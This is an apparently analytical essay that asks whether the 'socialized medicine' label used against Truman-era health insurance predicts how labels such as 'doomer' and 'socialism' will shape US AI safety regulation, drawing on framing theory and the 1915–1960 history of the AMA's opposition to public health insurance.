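# "Socialized medicine" and "doomerism": do hostile labels for US health reform predict those for AI safety regulation?

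## The two debates and what it means for a label to stick

For about a century, US opponents of public health insurance have called it "socialized medicine" to tie it to socialism and communism, whether or not government would employ the doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main organization of US physicians, used the phrase most heavily against the plan of Harry S. Truman, the Democratic president from 1945 to 1953. In the newer debate over what rules government should set for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), critics call people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe "doomers" and their outlook "doomerism". Some critics call the proposed rules socialism.

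These are all pejorative labels, short names that opponents choose for a proposal or its supporters because people dislike what the name calls to mind. The health care record is long and includes a clear defeat for Truman. How far it can be used to predict the future of AI politics depends first on what each set of proposals would have government do.

Public provision means that government pays for a service or supplies it, as Medicare pays for the care of older Americans. Regulation means that government sets rules for private firms without owning them or supplying the service, as when it inspects restaurants. National health insurance is public provision because a compulsory public scheme pays for everyone's care, even though private doctors and hospitals usually supply it.

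### Truman's plan

In *A National Health Program*, Truman (1945) asked Congress for five things: federal money for new hospitals, larger public health programs, support for medical research and training, insurance against medical bills, and insurance against wages lost to sickness. The medical historian Markel (2014) writes in *69 years ago, a president pitches his idea for national health care* that the two insurance schemes provoked the loudest opposition.

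The plan for medical bills would have extended the existing system of compulsory social insurance. Workers would pay premiums into a national fund while they were well, and the fund would pay doctors, hospitals, dentists, nurses and laboratories when they or their families fell ill. Public agencies would pay the premiums of the poor. Truman estimated the total cost at about 4 percent of earnings, counting perhaps the first $3,600 of a person's yearly pay, and left Congress to decide how to split it between premiums and general taxes. By his figures, only 3 or 4 percent of Americans then had comprehensive medical insurance.

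The plan changed almost nothing about who worked for whom. Doctors could join the system full time, part time or not at all, and could turn patients away. Hospitals would keep their own administrations. Patients would choose their doctors and could still pay privately for care outside the system, just as parents who pay school taxes can send a child to a private school. The federal government would help pay for new hospitals but would not build, own or run them.

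Truman answered the label in the same message by defining it: "Socialized medicine means that all doctors work as employees of government." By that strict definition, he was right that his plan was not socialized medicine, because a public fund would pay the bills of private doctors. The hospitals that the US government runs for military veterans do fit the definition. But the label had some basis, since every worker would have had to pay into the fund, and a fund that pays most medical bills has considerable leverage over doctors it does not employ. The label was wrong about employment but vaguely right about a larger role for government, which may be part of why Truman's definition did so little to stop people from using it.

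Truman sent his first health insurance proposal on November 19, 1945, though popular accounts often date the plan to 1947. They also often wrongly credit the phrase "socialized medicine" to a public relations firm that the AMA hired to fight the plan. An AMA official used the phrase as praise in 1917, and by the 1930s opponents of public health insurance routinely used it as an attack. Truman complained in his 1945 proposal that some people had already "misnamed" health insurance "socialized medicine".

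Truman sent the plan to Congress again on May 19, 1947, this time calling insurance "the American way of accomplishing our objective" (Truman, 1947). He made the case once more on April 22, 1949, again with the assurance that doctors would not become government employees (Truman, 1949). The AMA ran its largest campaign against the plan in 1949 and 1950.

Any claim about the label's effect has to fit the order of events. According to Markel, the first bill had no chance once Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1946 elections, and the plan was revived only when Truman and the Democrats won in 1948. The AMA was already calling the first bill "socialized medicine", but its largest campaign came years later and so can't explain that bill's failure.

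### What AI safety proposals ask for

AI safety regulation means rules to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The most detailed recent federal example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would apply to companies that train "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

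The duties grow with the size of the company, as the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.
- Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year.
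- Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain a licensed outside verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and it could also go to court.

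California, New York and Illinois each already have a law on frontier models, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. These laws raise the question of preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, while leaving them free to legislate on matters such as the protection of minors. Its sponsors argue in the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that one national standard prevents a "patchwork" of state rules.

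People who want strong rules disagree about this bargain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that preemption can take effect immediately, while the federal testing methods and certified assessors meant to replace state law do not exist yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, also objects to the preemption clause and to the lack of a whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Another advocacy group, Public Knowledge, came to support the bill after its sponsors narrowed the clause, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. So opposition to a particular AI safety bill is, by itself, poor evidence of opposition to AI safety rules.

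Other proposals range from milder to much stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and put a duty of care on AI firms, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In a letter of November 19, 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked his party's leaders to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would advance themselves without people directing the work (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont goes furthest and has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress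 With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

Roughly, one camp wants binding tests, audits and liability, and some of its members want AI development to stop. The other, which includes much of the industry and its investors, prefers light federal rules that displace state ones. Some of its richest members fund super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. Neither camp belongs to a single party. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were jointly pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

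Most of this is still unresolved. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. We know how Truman's plan ended, but not yet what will happen to the federal AI bills.

### Labels, and three ways for them to stick

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in people's judgement, and a label does this in a few words. Some labels classify the proposal, such as "socialized medicine" and "socialism", while others classify its supporters, such as "doomers". The AMA used both kinds: it attacked the bill as "socialized medicine" and, Markel writes, derided the Truman administration as "followers of the Moscow party line".

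The two labels call for different replies. Truman could use a message to Congress to define socialized medicine and show that his plan did not fit the definition. The same kind of reply doesn't work against "doomer", because no clause in a bill can prove that its author has a sensible temperament. The best reply is probably to change who is seen to support the bill, which takes longer.

People also say that a label "stuck" when they mean quite different things:

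- A label sticks in use when people beyond its authors adopt it. Newspapers, neutral officials and even the targets themselves start to say it. The evidence is a record of who used the word and when.
- It sticks in opinion when it lowers support for the proposal. The best evidence is a split-sample experiment, a survey in which randomly chosen groups see different wordings, so that differences in their answers can be put down to the wording.
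- It sticks in outcome when it helps to defeat or weaken the proposal. This is the hardest to show, because a bill that fails under a hostile label may have failed for other reasons.

A label can do one of these things without doing the others. Everyone may know a word without anyone changing their mind because of it, or a word may shift opinion in a survey while the bill still passes. The defeat of Truman's health plan shows why the third kind of evidence is hard to interpret. Besides the AMA's lobbying and advertising, Markel lists the spread of private insurance among the middle class, unions that began to bargain for health benefits, and the Korean War. Any of those three could have reduced support for the plan even if nobody had ever said "socialized medicine".

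These distinctions turn the question of whether the history of the health care debate predicts the AI debate into three testable predictions.

1. *Who will apply the labels.* If AI follows health care, most of the labelling will come from organized groups whose income or independence the rules would touch. In the 1940s that was the doctors' association. For AI it would be developers, their investors and the groups they fund. The prediction fails if the labels come mainly from people with no such stake.
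2. *Which labels they will choose.* The precedent points to a label on the proposal that ties it to a feared political system, so "socialism" or something close to it. If opponents of AI rules reach mostly for "doomer", they have borrowed the AMA's secondary weapon and left the main one on the shelf.
3. *Whether the labels will reduce support.* People who meet the label should back the rules less than similar people who do not. A result near zero in well-run experiments would count against this even if the label were everywhere in the press.

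The history is hard to apply to AI mainly because most AI safety proposals are regulation, while Truman's plan was public provision. His plan would have passed a large part of the country's medical spending through a public fund. The FRONTIER Act would not buy AI for anyone. Developers would still own their models, sell access to them, and retain the outside organizations that serve as verifiers. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal government's AI testing center, against $15 million now (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), but that money would have paid for inspecting AI, not providing it. Opponents therefore have a weaker basis for calling these proposals socialism than the AMA had for Truman's plan.

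It is unclear how much the extra distance matters. The AMA was already stretching the phrase in 1945, and Truman's strict definition did not stop it. The AI bill also goes further than Truman's proposal in one respect, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing or using a model, while nothing in Truman's message would have let an official order a doctor to stop practicing. To someone who takes "socialism" to mean state control of business and does not much care who pays, the word might fit the FRONTIER Act about as well as it fitted national health insurance.

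The compulsion also falls on different people. Truman's plan would have taken premiums from nearly every worker's pay, and it involved every family's own doctor. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Voters can picture a loss more easily when they hear that government is coming between patients and their doctors than when it is coming between a very large company and its unreleased model. So if "socialism" fails to catch on as a name for AI rules, that could mean hostile labels have lost their force, or only that this one may need a public program to describe. "Doomer" does not depend on the type of policy, because it describes the people who want regulation and would fit them equally well whether they asked for an audit or a state-owned laboratory.

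## Theories of how a hostile label changes opinion

A hostile label could turn someone against an AI safety bill in at least four ways. It could add weight to an objection they already have, transfer their dislike of something else to the bill, show them which party wants the bill, or lead them to stop listening to its supporters. Several of these can happen at once, but each should change different people's minds, so surveys and experiments can partly tell them apart.

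### Changing what counts most

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explained framing in 2007 with a simple model of an attitude. A person scores a proposal on several considerations, gives each one a weight, and adds up the results:

attitude = sum of (weight × evaluation)

The evaluation is how good or bad the proposal looks on one point, such as cost. The weight is how much that point matters to the person, and the weights add up to 1.

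Suppose a voter is considering a law that would make companies test advanced AI models. The voter rates the law +2 for preventing disaster, −1 for cost and −2 for government control. When opponents start calling the law "socialism", the voter thinks more about government control and less about preventing disaster and cost.

| Consideration | Evaluation | Weight before | Result before | Weight after | Result after |
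|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing disaster | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Cost | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Government control | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Attitude | | | +0.3 | | −0.6 |

The voter has gone from mild support to opposition without changing any belief about the law. A much smaller shift in the weights would have been enough. If the weights on disaster and cost keep their original ratio of five to three, the voter opposes the law once the weight on government control passes about 0.30.

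Small shifts matter because politics rarely lets people express a mild opinion. The political scientist Murray Edelman pointed out in *The Creation of Political Beliefs Through Categorization* (1975) that citizens can't divide their vote in proportion to their doubts. A voter at +0.3 and a voter at +1.5 both count as a yes, but the voter at +0.3 is far easier to lose.

The model also predicts who will resist the label. Suppose another voter agrees about disaster and cost but wants government to control AI, and rates the law +2 on that point. The same change in weights moves this voter from +1.1 to +1.4. So a label that works by changing weights should mostly affect people who already had the objection, and should make some others more supportive. It would count against the model if support fell just as much among people who don't mind government control, or if it fell among people whose priorities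 had stayed the same.

Some evidence counts against the idea that labels work by changing how much weight people give an issue. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reexamined four cases in which campaigns or news coverage had apparently changed how much an issue weighed in people's judgement of politicians. Using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, he found little sign that the weights had changed. Instead, some people learned from the coverage where the parties or candidates stood, and often then adopted their own side's position. These cases concern judgements of politicians, not labels on bills, so they don't settle the matter here, but they do show that other changes in opinion are easy to mistake for a shift in weights. The experiments in Slothuus's *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* also suggest that weighting explains only part of a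 frame's effect, since frames worked through different psychological processes in different people.

### Passing on an existing dislike

A label could also change the evaluations. In the example, suppose the weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the word "socialism" lowers the voter's evaluation of government control from −2 to −4. The total falls from +0.3 to −0.1. The voter's dislike of socialism has spread to a law they had previously seen as a kind of inspection.

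The theory of symbolic politics holds that people acquire strong political likes and dislikes early in life, and that the right symbol can evoke them decades later. *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980) compared such long-standing attitudes with self-interest as explanations of voters' views on four issues, including national health insurance. Attitudes such as ideology and party loyalty explained a good deal, while self-interest explained very little. Herek (1986) reports that critics objected that this line of research defined self-interest too narrowly, which would make symbols look more powerful than they are.

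Reny and Sears, in *Hands Off My Obamacare*, found a limit to the pattern. In a monthly poll about health policy after the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law known as Obamacare, symbolic attitudes again far outweighed self-interest. But in data from more than a million respondents, both were associated with the choice people had to make between buying insurance and paying a fine. Symbols may matter most when an opinion has no direct consequences for the person who holds it, as is true of most people's opinions about AI testing, at least for now.

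A hostile label can make people dislike a proposal through inference as well as feeling. Edelman argued that when people put something in a category, they also assume it has properties they have never observed. Someone who hears the testing law called socialism may assume that officials will run the AI laboratories, though the law doesn't provide for this.

People can also deny that a label fits. Ozer, Sullivan and Van (2022), in *Viewed from Different Engels?*, argue that Americans mostly use "socialism" to express approval or disapproval, not to describe a type of policy. Someone who dislikes socialism but likes Social Security, the federal pension program, can deny that Social Security is socialist. That person's opinion of the policy then determines whether they accept the label, which is the reverse of what the theory requires. Consistent with this, calling popular welfare programs socialist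 did not reduce support for them in the paper's experiment.

If people transfer their dislike of a label to the policy, hearing "socialized medicine" should reduce support most among those who most dislike socialism. If their support falls no further than anyone else's, something other than transfer is causing the drop.

### Showing which side is for it

Someone who hears a bill called "socialism" can probably guess that Republicans are attacking it, because they have long used the word against Democrats. A loyal Republican can then oppose the bill, and a loyal Democrat support it, without thinking about testing or cost. Lenz found people doing this in the cases he studied. They don't need to do the weighing described in the first example, or perhaps they do it afterwards to justify their choice.

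A label that works as a party cue should push the two parties' voters apart. It should have little effect once people know where each party stands, because it would tell them nothing new. It would count against this explanation if the label reduced support equally in both parties, or if it reduced support just as much when respondents were told that a Republican and a Democrat had written the bill together.

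AI bills should give only a weak party cue now. The FRONTIER Act has one sponsor from each party, and Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together on another bill. "Doomer" isn't obviously linked to either party, but that could change quickly if one party's leaders started using the word.

### Discrediting the speaker

A voter who has never trained an AI model has to rely on other people to judge whether testing would prevent a disaster. An opponent can weaken the voter's confidence in testing, without disputing the evidence, by making the people who warn of disaster look foolish or unstable. In the example, if the voter decides these people are doomers and cuts the rating for preventing disaster from +2 to +1, the law's total falls from +0.3 to −0.2.

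Psychologists have good reason to expect such an effect. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on how wording affects judgement, that people resist a message more when they think the speaker lacks credibility. Edelman gave an example similar to the AI case. He wrote that state mental hospitals hold patients who believe they could save the world if only people would listen. Many politicians and committed ideologues believe the same of themselves, and Edelman saw little reason in history to think they are right more often. Yet most people see the patients as irrational because a psychiatrist has classified them as sick, and see high officials as more competent than average.

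Calling someone a "doomer" is an amateur diagnosis of this kind. It treats their prediction as a symptom, so a more alarming warning looks like further evidence of the condition.

The label's effect should depend on who is speaking. "Doomer" should greatly weaken an argument from a full-time AI safety campaigner but barely weaken the same argument from an insurance executive or a general, because the label fits them badly. It should also barely affect people who have never heard the warnings, because they have nothing to discount. If support fell by the same amount in all these cases, the label would be working in some other way.

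Listeners also learn something about a speaker from the names the speaker calls other people. Flusberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people read news reports of an alleged sexual assault. Some reports called the accuser the victim, and others the accused man. Readers tended to side with whoever the report called the victim, but the effect was significant only among those who said this language had influenced them. These readers seem to have inferred that the writer chose the word for a reason. Someone who hears an investor call a critic a "doomer" may similarly infer something about what the investor wants.

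### Vague words and stock arguments

Both "socialism" and "doomer" are vague, which mostly helps opponents of health reform and AI regulation. Edelman wrote in 1964 (quoted by Ozer and colleagues) that people "read their own meanings into situations that are unclear or provocative of emotion". One listener may associate "socialism" with high taxes, another with the Soviet Union, and a third with an official who overrules the family doctor. They can all oppose the same bill without agreeing on what is wrong with it, so its sponsor has no single charge to answer. Truman's strict definition of socialized medicine dealt with only one of these meanings.

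Vagueness can also weaken a hostile label, because supporters can associate the word with Sweden as easily as opponents can associate it with North Korea. Edelman's theory is hard to test, because if every listener supplies a private meaning, almost any reaction will fit. Researchers can test it only if they ask people what the word brought to mind before they ask about the policy.

The economist Albert Hirschman's classification of arguments against reform helps identify what a hostile label stands for. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he observed that opponents of a popular reform usually accept its goal, sincerely or not, and attack the means with one of three arguments. The perversity argument is that the reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. The futility argument is that it will change nothing important. The jeopardy argument is that it might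 work but would endanger something people already value, especially an older reform.

"Socialized medicine" and "socialism" mainly express what Hirschman called the jeopardy argument. He wrote that opponents of the welfare state say it threatens both individual rights and democratic government. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) includes economic growth among the things a reform might endanger, and growth is probably the more natural worry about AI rules. Hirschman thought it was hard to convince people that a reform costs too much, because they have to compare very different costs and benefits. A one-word label leaves out that comparison. He thought the jeopardy argument was more compelling when the thing at risk was an earlier reform that people already prized.

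Other labels fit the other two arguments. "Regulatory capture", the charge that rules meant to restrain big companies will end up serving them, is a perversity argument. "Red tape" suggests futility because it brings to mind forms that protect nobody. Any of these charges may be true of a particular bill. Sunstein accepts that evidence sometimes supports such arguments, though he thinks they are often speculation. Hirschman noted that people on the left also make the perversity and futility arguments when their opponents hold power.

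"Doomer" doesn't fit the scheme, because an opponent who uses it denies that there is much danger to prevent, rather than accepting the goal and questioning the means. Opponents use the label to answer reformers who argue that disaster is imminent unless government acts. Hirschman described that argument as a counterpart to jeopardy in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*.

Shorten's *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* adds some of what Hirschman left out, namely appeals to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. The AMA's remark about "followers of the Moscow party line" was an appeal to conspiracy, and so is any claim that AI safety advocates have invented a danger to take control of the industry.

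### Eight features that should help a label stick

The four mechanisms imply that some labels should change opinion more than others. The eight features below are hypotheses about what makes the difference. A single campaign may have most of them, so no single case can show which mattered.

1. *People already dislike what the label calls to mind.* This follows from transfer, since a word that people feel neutral about has no dislike to pass on. A new coinage such as "doomerism" has to get its bad meaning from "doom" or from the people who repeat it.
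2. *The label fits the proposal.* A consideration gains weight only if it seems relevant, and dislike passes only if people accept the category. The fit can be loose, because vague words stretch. For a label on the supporters, what matters is how well it fits the people whom the public sees making the case.
3. *The proposal is unfamiliar.* Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that new attention to an issue changes people's opinions when those opinions are not yet settled, and brings them into line with older beliefs. Settled opinions tend to stay put and simply count for more in other judgements. Transfer should therefore work better on a new kind of AI audit than on Social Security. Flusberg and colleagues likewise report that framing effects weaken, disappear or even backfire when people have strong prior attitudes.
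4. *People trust whoever applies the label.* This follows from the mechanism of discrediting the speaker, because each side is asking the public to doubt the other and the more trusted side has the advantage. Edelman also thought that an uncertain public accepts a category more readily from an authority.
5. *Its users outspend the other side.* Money buys repetition, which matters most for weighting, because a consideration has to come to mind before it can count. Some framing effects fade quickly, though others last for weeks. The gap in spending should matter more than the total, since supporters can pay to remind people of the disaster they want to prevent. A formal model of two rival advocates makes this idea precise.
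6. *One party adopts it.* This follows from the party cue. It should help a label stick in use, as politicians and friendly media repeat it, but it also limits the effect on opinion, because the other party's voters may rally to the proposal.
7. *Opponents can offer an alternative.* This follows from the weighting model once the voter compares two totals. Suppose the imaginary voter could have voluntary testing instead, rated +1 for preventing disaster and zero for cost and control. At the original weights it scores +0.5 against the law's +0.3, so the voter prefers it before hearing any label. After the label shifts the weights, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.9. An alternative also lets opponents accept the goal, as Hirschman said they like to do.
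8. *Events do not contradict it.* This follows from discrediting the speaker and from weighting, because a serious AI accident would make the people who warned of it more credible and disaster prevention more important. Edelman would expect less from events, since political beliefs rarely face a clear test and believers can usually explain away bad news. Still, an accident could embarrass people who say "doomer" before any law passes, while Americans could learn what a national health insurance program was like to live under only after Congress had created one.

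## The historical record of "socialized medicine"

### A word that reformers used first

Supporters of health insurance used the word "socialized" before their opponents took it over. As Schlabach shows in *Rationality & Welfare*, a history of the American debate over social insurance up to 1935, medical reformers of the 1910s used it to describe doctors who worked in groups and shared specialists and laboratories. They did not particularly mean government control. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio State Board of Health wrote in 1916 that "the socialization of medical service must come". People also used the full phrase as praise. According to Knoll's *Timing is Everything* (2021), the New York Times quoted a Dr. Geier in July 1917 as saying that socialized medicine would catch disease early and cut general sickness by half.

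Many doctors in private practice disliked what the word described. The number of free clinics, then called dispensaries, grew sevenfold between 1900 and 1915, and doctors complained that the clinics treated people who could afford to pay. The AMA's committee on social insurance calculated that general practitioners were equipped to handle only about 27 percent of the clinics' cases. Some of these doctors did not object to government money. Eden Delphey, a leader of the opposition in New York, argued in 1917 that if health was a public asset, the state should pay for everyone's treatment. That would have required more public spending than the insurance bill he was fighting.

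So the early quarrel was partly about who would organize a doctor's work, which may be why the AMA later applied the phrase to private arrangements as well. In *Socialized Medicine Belittled on Campaign Trail* (Rovner 2007), Jonathan Oberlander, a professor of health policy, says the association once called health maintenance organizations, a kind of private health plan, socialized medicine. He thinks people can apply the term to almost anything because it has no precise meaning.

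### German insurance, 1915 to 1920

In late 1915 and early 1916 the American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group, published drafts of a health insurance bill for the states to adopt. The bill would have required coverage for industrial workers earning less than $1,260 a year. Employers and workers would each have paid 40 percent of the premium, and the state 20 percent. The insurance would have provided medical and hospital care, cash during sickness and a funeral benefit.

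The AMA helped the reformers at first. Alexander Lambert, the New York physician who chaired its committee on social insurance, worked with them on the draft, and the association's journal ran favorable editorials. But Lambert admitted in 1917 that about 80 percent of doctors opposed the measure. In 1920 the AMA's delegates voted to oppose any compulsory insurance that provided medical care.

Germany had created the first national system in 1883, which seriously embarrassed American reformers once the two countries were at war. Frederick Hoffman, a German-born vice president of the Prudential insurance company, campaigned against health insurance from 1915 to 1920. He said Americans had a duty "to oppose German ideas of government control and state socialism" (*Scientific Racism, Insurance, and Opposition to the Welfare State*, 2003). In January 1918 a Los Angeles Times editorial warned that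 "German paternalism" was trying to fasten itself on California (collected in the newspaper's *From Kaisercare to Hillarycare*, 2007).

The opponents were also better organized than most reformers. McQuade (1920), in *Compulsory Health Insurance*, described a guild of 4,000 physicians, dentists and druggists in Kings County, New York. Its members asked every candidate for the state legislature to pledge to vote against compulsory insurance. They campaigned against those who refused by talking to patients at the sickbed and in the dentist's chair. McQuade, who supported the guild, credited it with defeating ten candidates. One speaker called the bill's altruism false and "conceived in Germany", but spent most of his speech on fees and medical licenses.

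According to Hoffman's *The Wages of Sickness* (2001), employers, insurers and conservative politicians joined doctors in opposing compulsory health insurance. The labor movement was divided. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, opposed it, while some New York unions were among its strongest supporters.

There is strong evidence that opponents called health insurance German, but it is less clear that they switched to calling it Bolshevik in these years, as popular accounts often claim they did after the Russian Revolution. Schlabach's example is a 1920 remark by the Chicago surgeon Malcolm Harris. Supporters had been telling doctors that health insurance was inevitable because other countries had it, and Harris replied that one might as well say the same of Bolshevism or anarchy. He was attacking the argument from inevitability, not claiming that the bill came from Moscow.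 In an article from the same year, McQuade still blamed Germany and described health insurance as Bismarck's old method of keeping socialists quiet, which is nearly the opposite of calling it socialism.

California voted on health insurance in November 1918, a few days before the war ended, when calling the measure German was likely to hurt it most. It lost by 358,324 votes to 133,858, or 72.8 percent to 27.2 percent, according to the ballot record for *Health Insurance* (1918). But the label was probably not the main reason. *The Political Economy of State Provided Health Insurance in the Progressive Era*, a statistical study of that vote, finds that interest groups, especially doctors, did persuade voters but can't by themselves account for so large a defeat. Voters also didn't want to pay for an expensive measure with unpredictable results. In New York, where opponents also called health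 insurance German, the state Senate passed health insurance bills in 1919 and 1920, but a powerful Speaker blocked them in the other chamber.

### From "medical soviets" to Truman

The next large target was a report by the Committee on the Costs of Medical Care. The committee had forty-eight members, among them doctors, economists and businessmen, and foundations gave it $1 million for five years of research, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Committee on the Costs of Medical Care Presents in Final Report*. In 1932 the committee's majority recommended group practices organized around hospitals, with voluntary insurance to help patients pay.

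The word was still used both neutrally and as an accusation. The Harvard Crimson's *Socialized Medical Service* (1932) reported that the majority had suggested "the socialization of medical attention". The AMA called the recommendations socialized medicine and the people behind them "medical soviets". Knoll writes that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal also called the plan socialized and radical. By then the label was established, even though participation would have been voluntary.

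According to the Cry Wolf Project, an online collection of opponents' statements, AMA journal editor Morris Fishbein said in January 1935 that the association opposed group practice and health insurance "because they are un-American". The Social Security Act of that year contained no health insurance. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers had wanted to include it but feared that it would stop the rest of the bill from passing. Opponents had therefore won without a vote, though it's impossible to say how much of the advisers' fear came from the label rather than from the doctors who used it.

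Ten years later, coverage in the Los Angeles Times came close to testing whether the label depended on the policy or the party. In December 1944 Earl Warren, California's Republican governor, proposed compulsory health insurance for the state. The newspaper, which was close to the Republican Party, said his plan needed "mature consideration". In July 1945, discussing the national plan that Democrats wanted, it warned against socialized medicine and described the choice as "The Family Physician vs. the Government Doctor". The newspaper conceded in 2007 that it had treated Warren's plan much more gently than Truman's, though the two were similar. Party isn't the only possible reason for the difference, since a national program is bigger than a state one, and by 1949 the newspaper opposed Warren's plan outright.

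So Truman inherited a label that had been in hostile use for more than a decade when he sent Congress his plan in November 1945. The Social Security Administration's *The Evolution of Medicare* gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agency's own staff had drafted the bills, so its history leans toward their supporters, but it still lists many causes of the defeat besides the doctors:

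- In 1946 the bill's sponsors couldn't even get a hearing in the House Ways and Means Committee, which controls tax legislation.
- Senator Robert Taft, an Ohio Republican, offered an alternative that the AMA informally liked, with $200 million in federal grants to help states pay for private insurance for the poor.
- By early 1948 Truman was reportedly calling health insurance an "ultimate aim", and he left it out of that year's State of the Union message.
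- His victory in November 1948 did not bring a clear majority for the bill.

The Harvard Crimson's *Fishbein Hits Health Plans at Med* (1948) shows Fishbein attacking socialized medicine two weeks after the 1948 election, before the AMA charged its members $25 each to fund a national campaign. Conditions for the campaign were unusually favorable, because the Communists won in China and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. The AMA also quoted Lenin as calling socialized medicine the keystone of the socialist state, but the quotation was false, as The Nation's *Paranoia Strikes Deep* notes. By the 1950 election, many candidates avoided taking any position on health insurance, which the Social Security Administration says had become a "pariah issue."

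### How Truman answered

When his definition of socialized medicine and his appeal to "the American way" did not stop the attacks, Truman questioned his opponents' motives. Time's *Old Act, New Lines* reported a speech at a county fair near Pittsburgh in which he accused "selfish interests" of running a "scare-word" campaign. He said they called public housing "collectivism", fair labor laws "statism" and farm price supports "socialism", and answered, "We don't care what they call it."

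Truman's best-known version came on October 10, 1952, while he was campaigning in Syracuse, New York, for Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate to succeed him. Taft had said that the great issue of the election was "creeping socialism". "Socialism is a scare word they have hurled at every advance", Truman replied, according to the Truman Library's *Rear Platform and Other Informal Remarks in New York* (1952). He said that over the previous twenty years opponents had called public power, Social Security, farm price supports, bank deposit insurance and independent labor unions socialism.

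Truman's plan for national health insurance isn't on that list. Everything he named already existed, so the audience could judge the old warnings by what had happened since. For example, the government had insured bank deposits for nearly two decades, and the United States was still capitalist. He couldn't make that argument for his plan, because Congress had never enacted it. His last reply was therefore probably his strongest, but it worked best for established programs, which no longer needed defending.

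Supporters in Congress mostly attacked the people who used the label. Representative John Dingell of Michigan, a sponsor of the bill, accused the AMA of trying to "doctor, drug, and slug" Americans into believing that insurance was communism, according to The New Republic's *American Medical Association vs National Insurance*. His accusation did not address patients' worries about whether they could keep their doctors.

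### Did the label follow the enemy of the day?

Opponents largely tied health insurance to the foreign enemy of the time, which was Germany when the United States was fighting it and the Soviet Union when Americans feared communism. They could even use the same facts for both. In 1920 McQuade described Bismarck's insurance as a trick to calm the socialists. *Socialized Medicine* (1960), from the free-market organization FEE, told the same story but concluded that Bismarck had tried "to fight communism by adopting communism".

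But some of the record doesn't fit. Frederick Hoffman was already complaining of "state socialism" during the First World War, so the charge of socialism accompanied the German one and didn't depend on a communist enemy. In 1944 and 1945 the US was again at war with Germany, where compulsory health insurance began, yet Los Angeles Times editorials warned about payroll taxes and "regimentation" rather than Germany. The phrase "socialized medicine" also outlived the Soviet Union. In 2007 Mitt Romney, a Republican candidate for president, attacked a Democratic health plan as "European-style", which associated it with some of America's closest allies.

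Opponents of reform kept making the same complaint, that government would control doctors and patients. The complaint was more frightening when they could link reform to a foreign enemy, but they could make it without one.

### Medicare: the same label loses

After Truman's health insurance plan failed, supporters stopped trying for universal coverage, the historian Beatrix Hoffman says in an article on Bunk, a history website. By December 1950 officials at the Social Security Administration had spent several months on a smaller idea, health insurance for people who received Social Security benefits. Most of these people were old. In 1950 two-thirds of older Americans had incomes under $1,000 a year and only one in eight had health insurance, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Fourth Round*.

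Nothing came of this until 1957, when Aime Forand, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced a bill that the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, had helped write. The federation had 14 million members and made the bill its top priority in Congress. The AMA resolved to defeat it, hired a public relations firm and urged doctors to cut their fees for elderly patients. The Ways and Means Committee voted the bill down 17 to 8 in March 1960.

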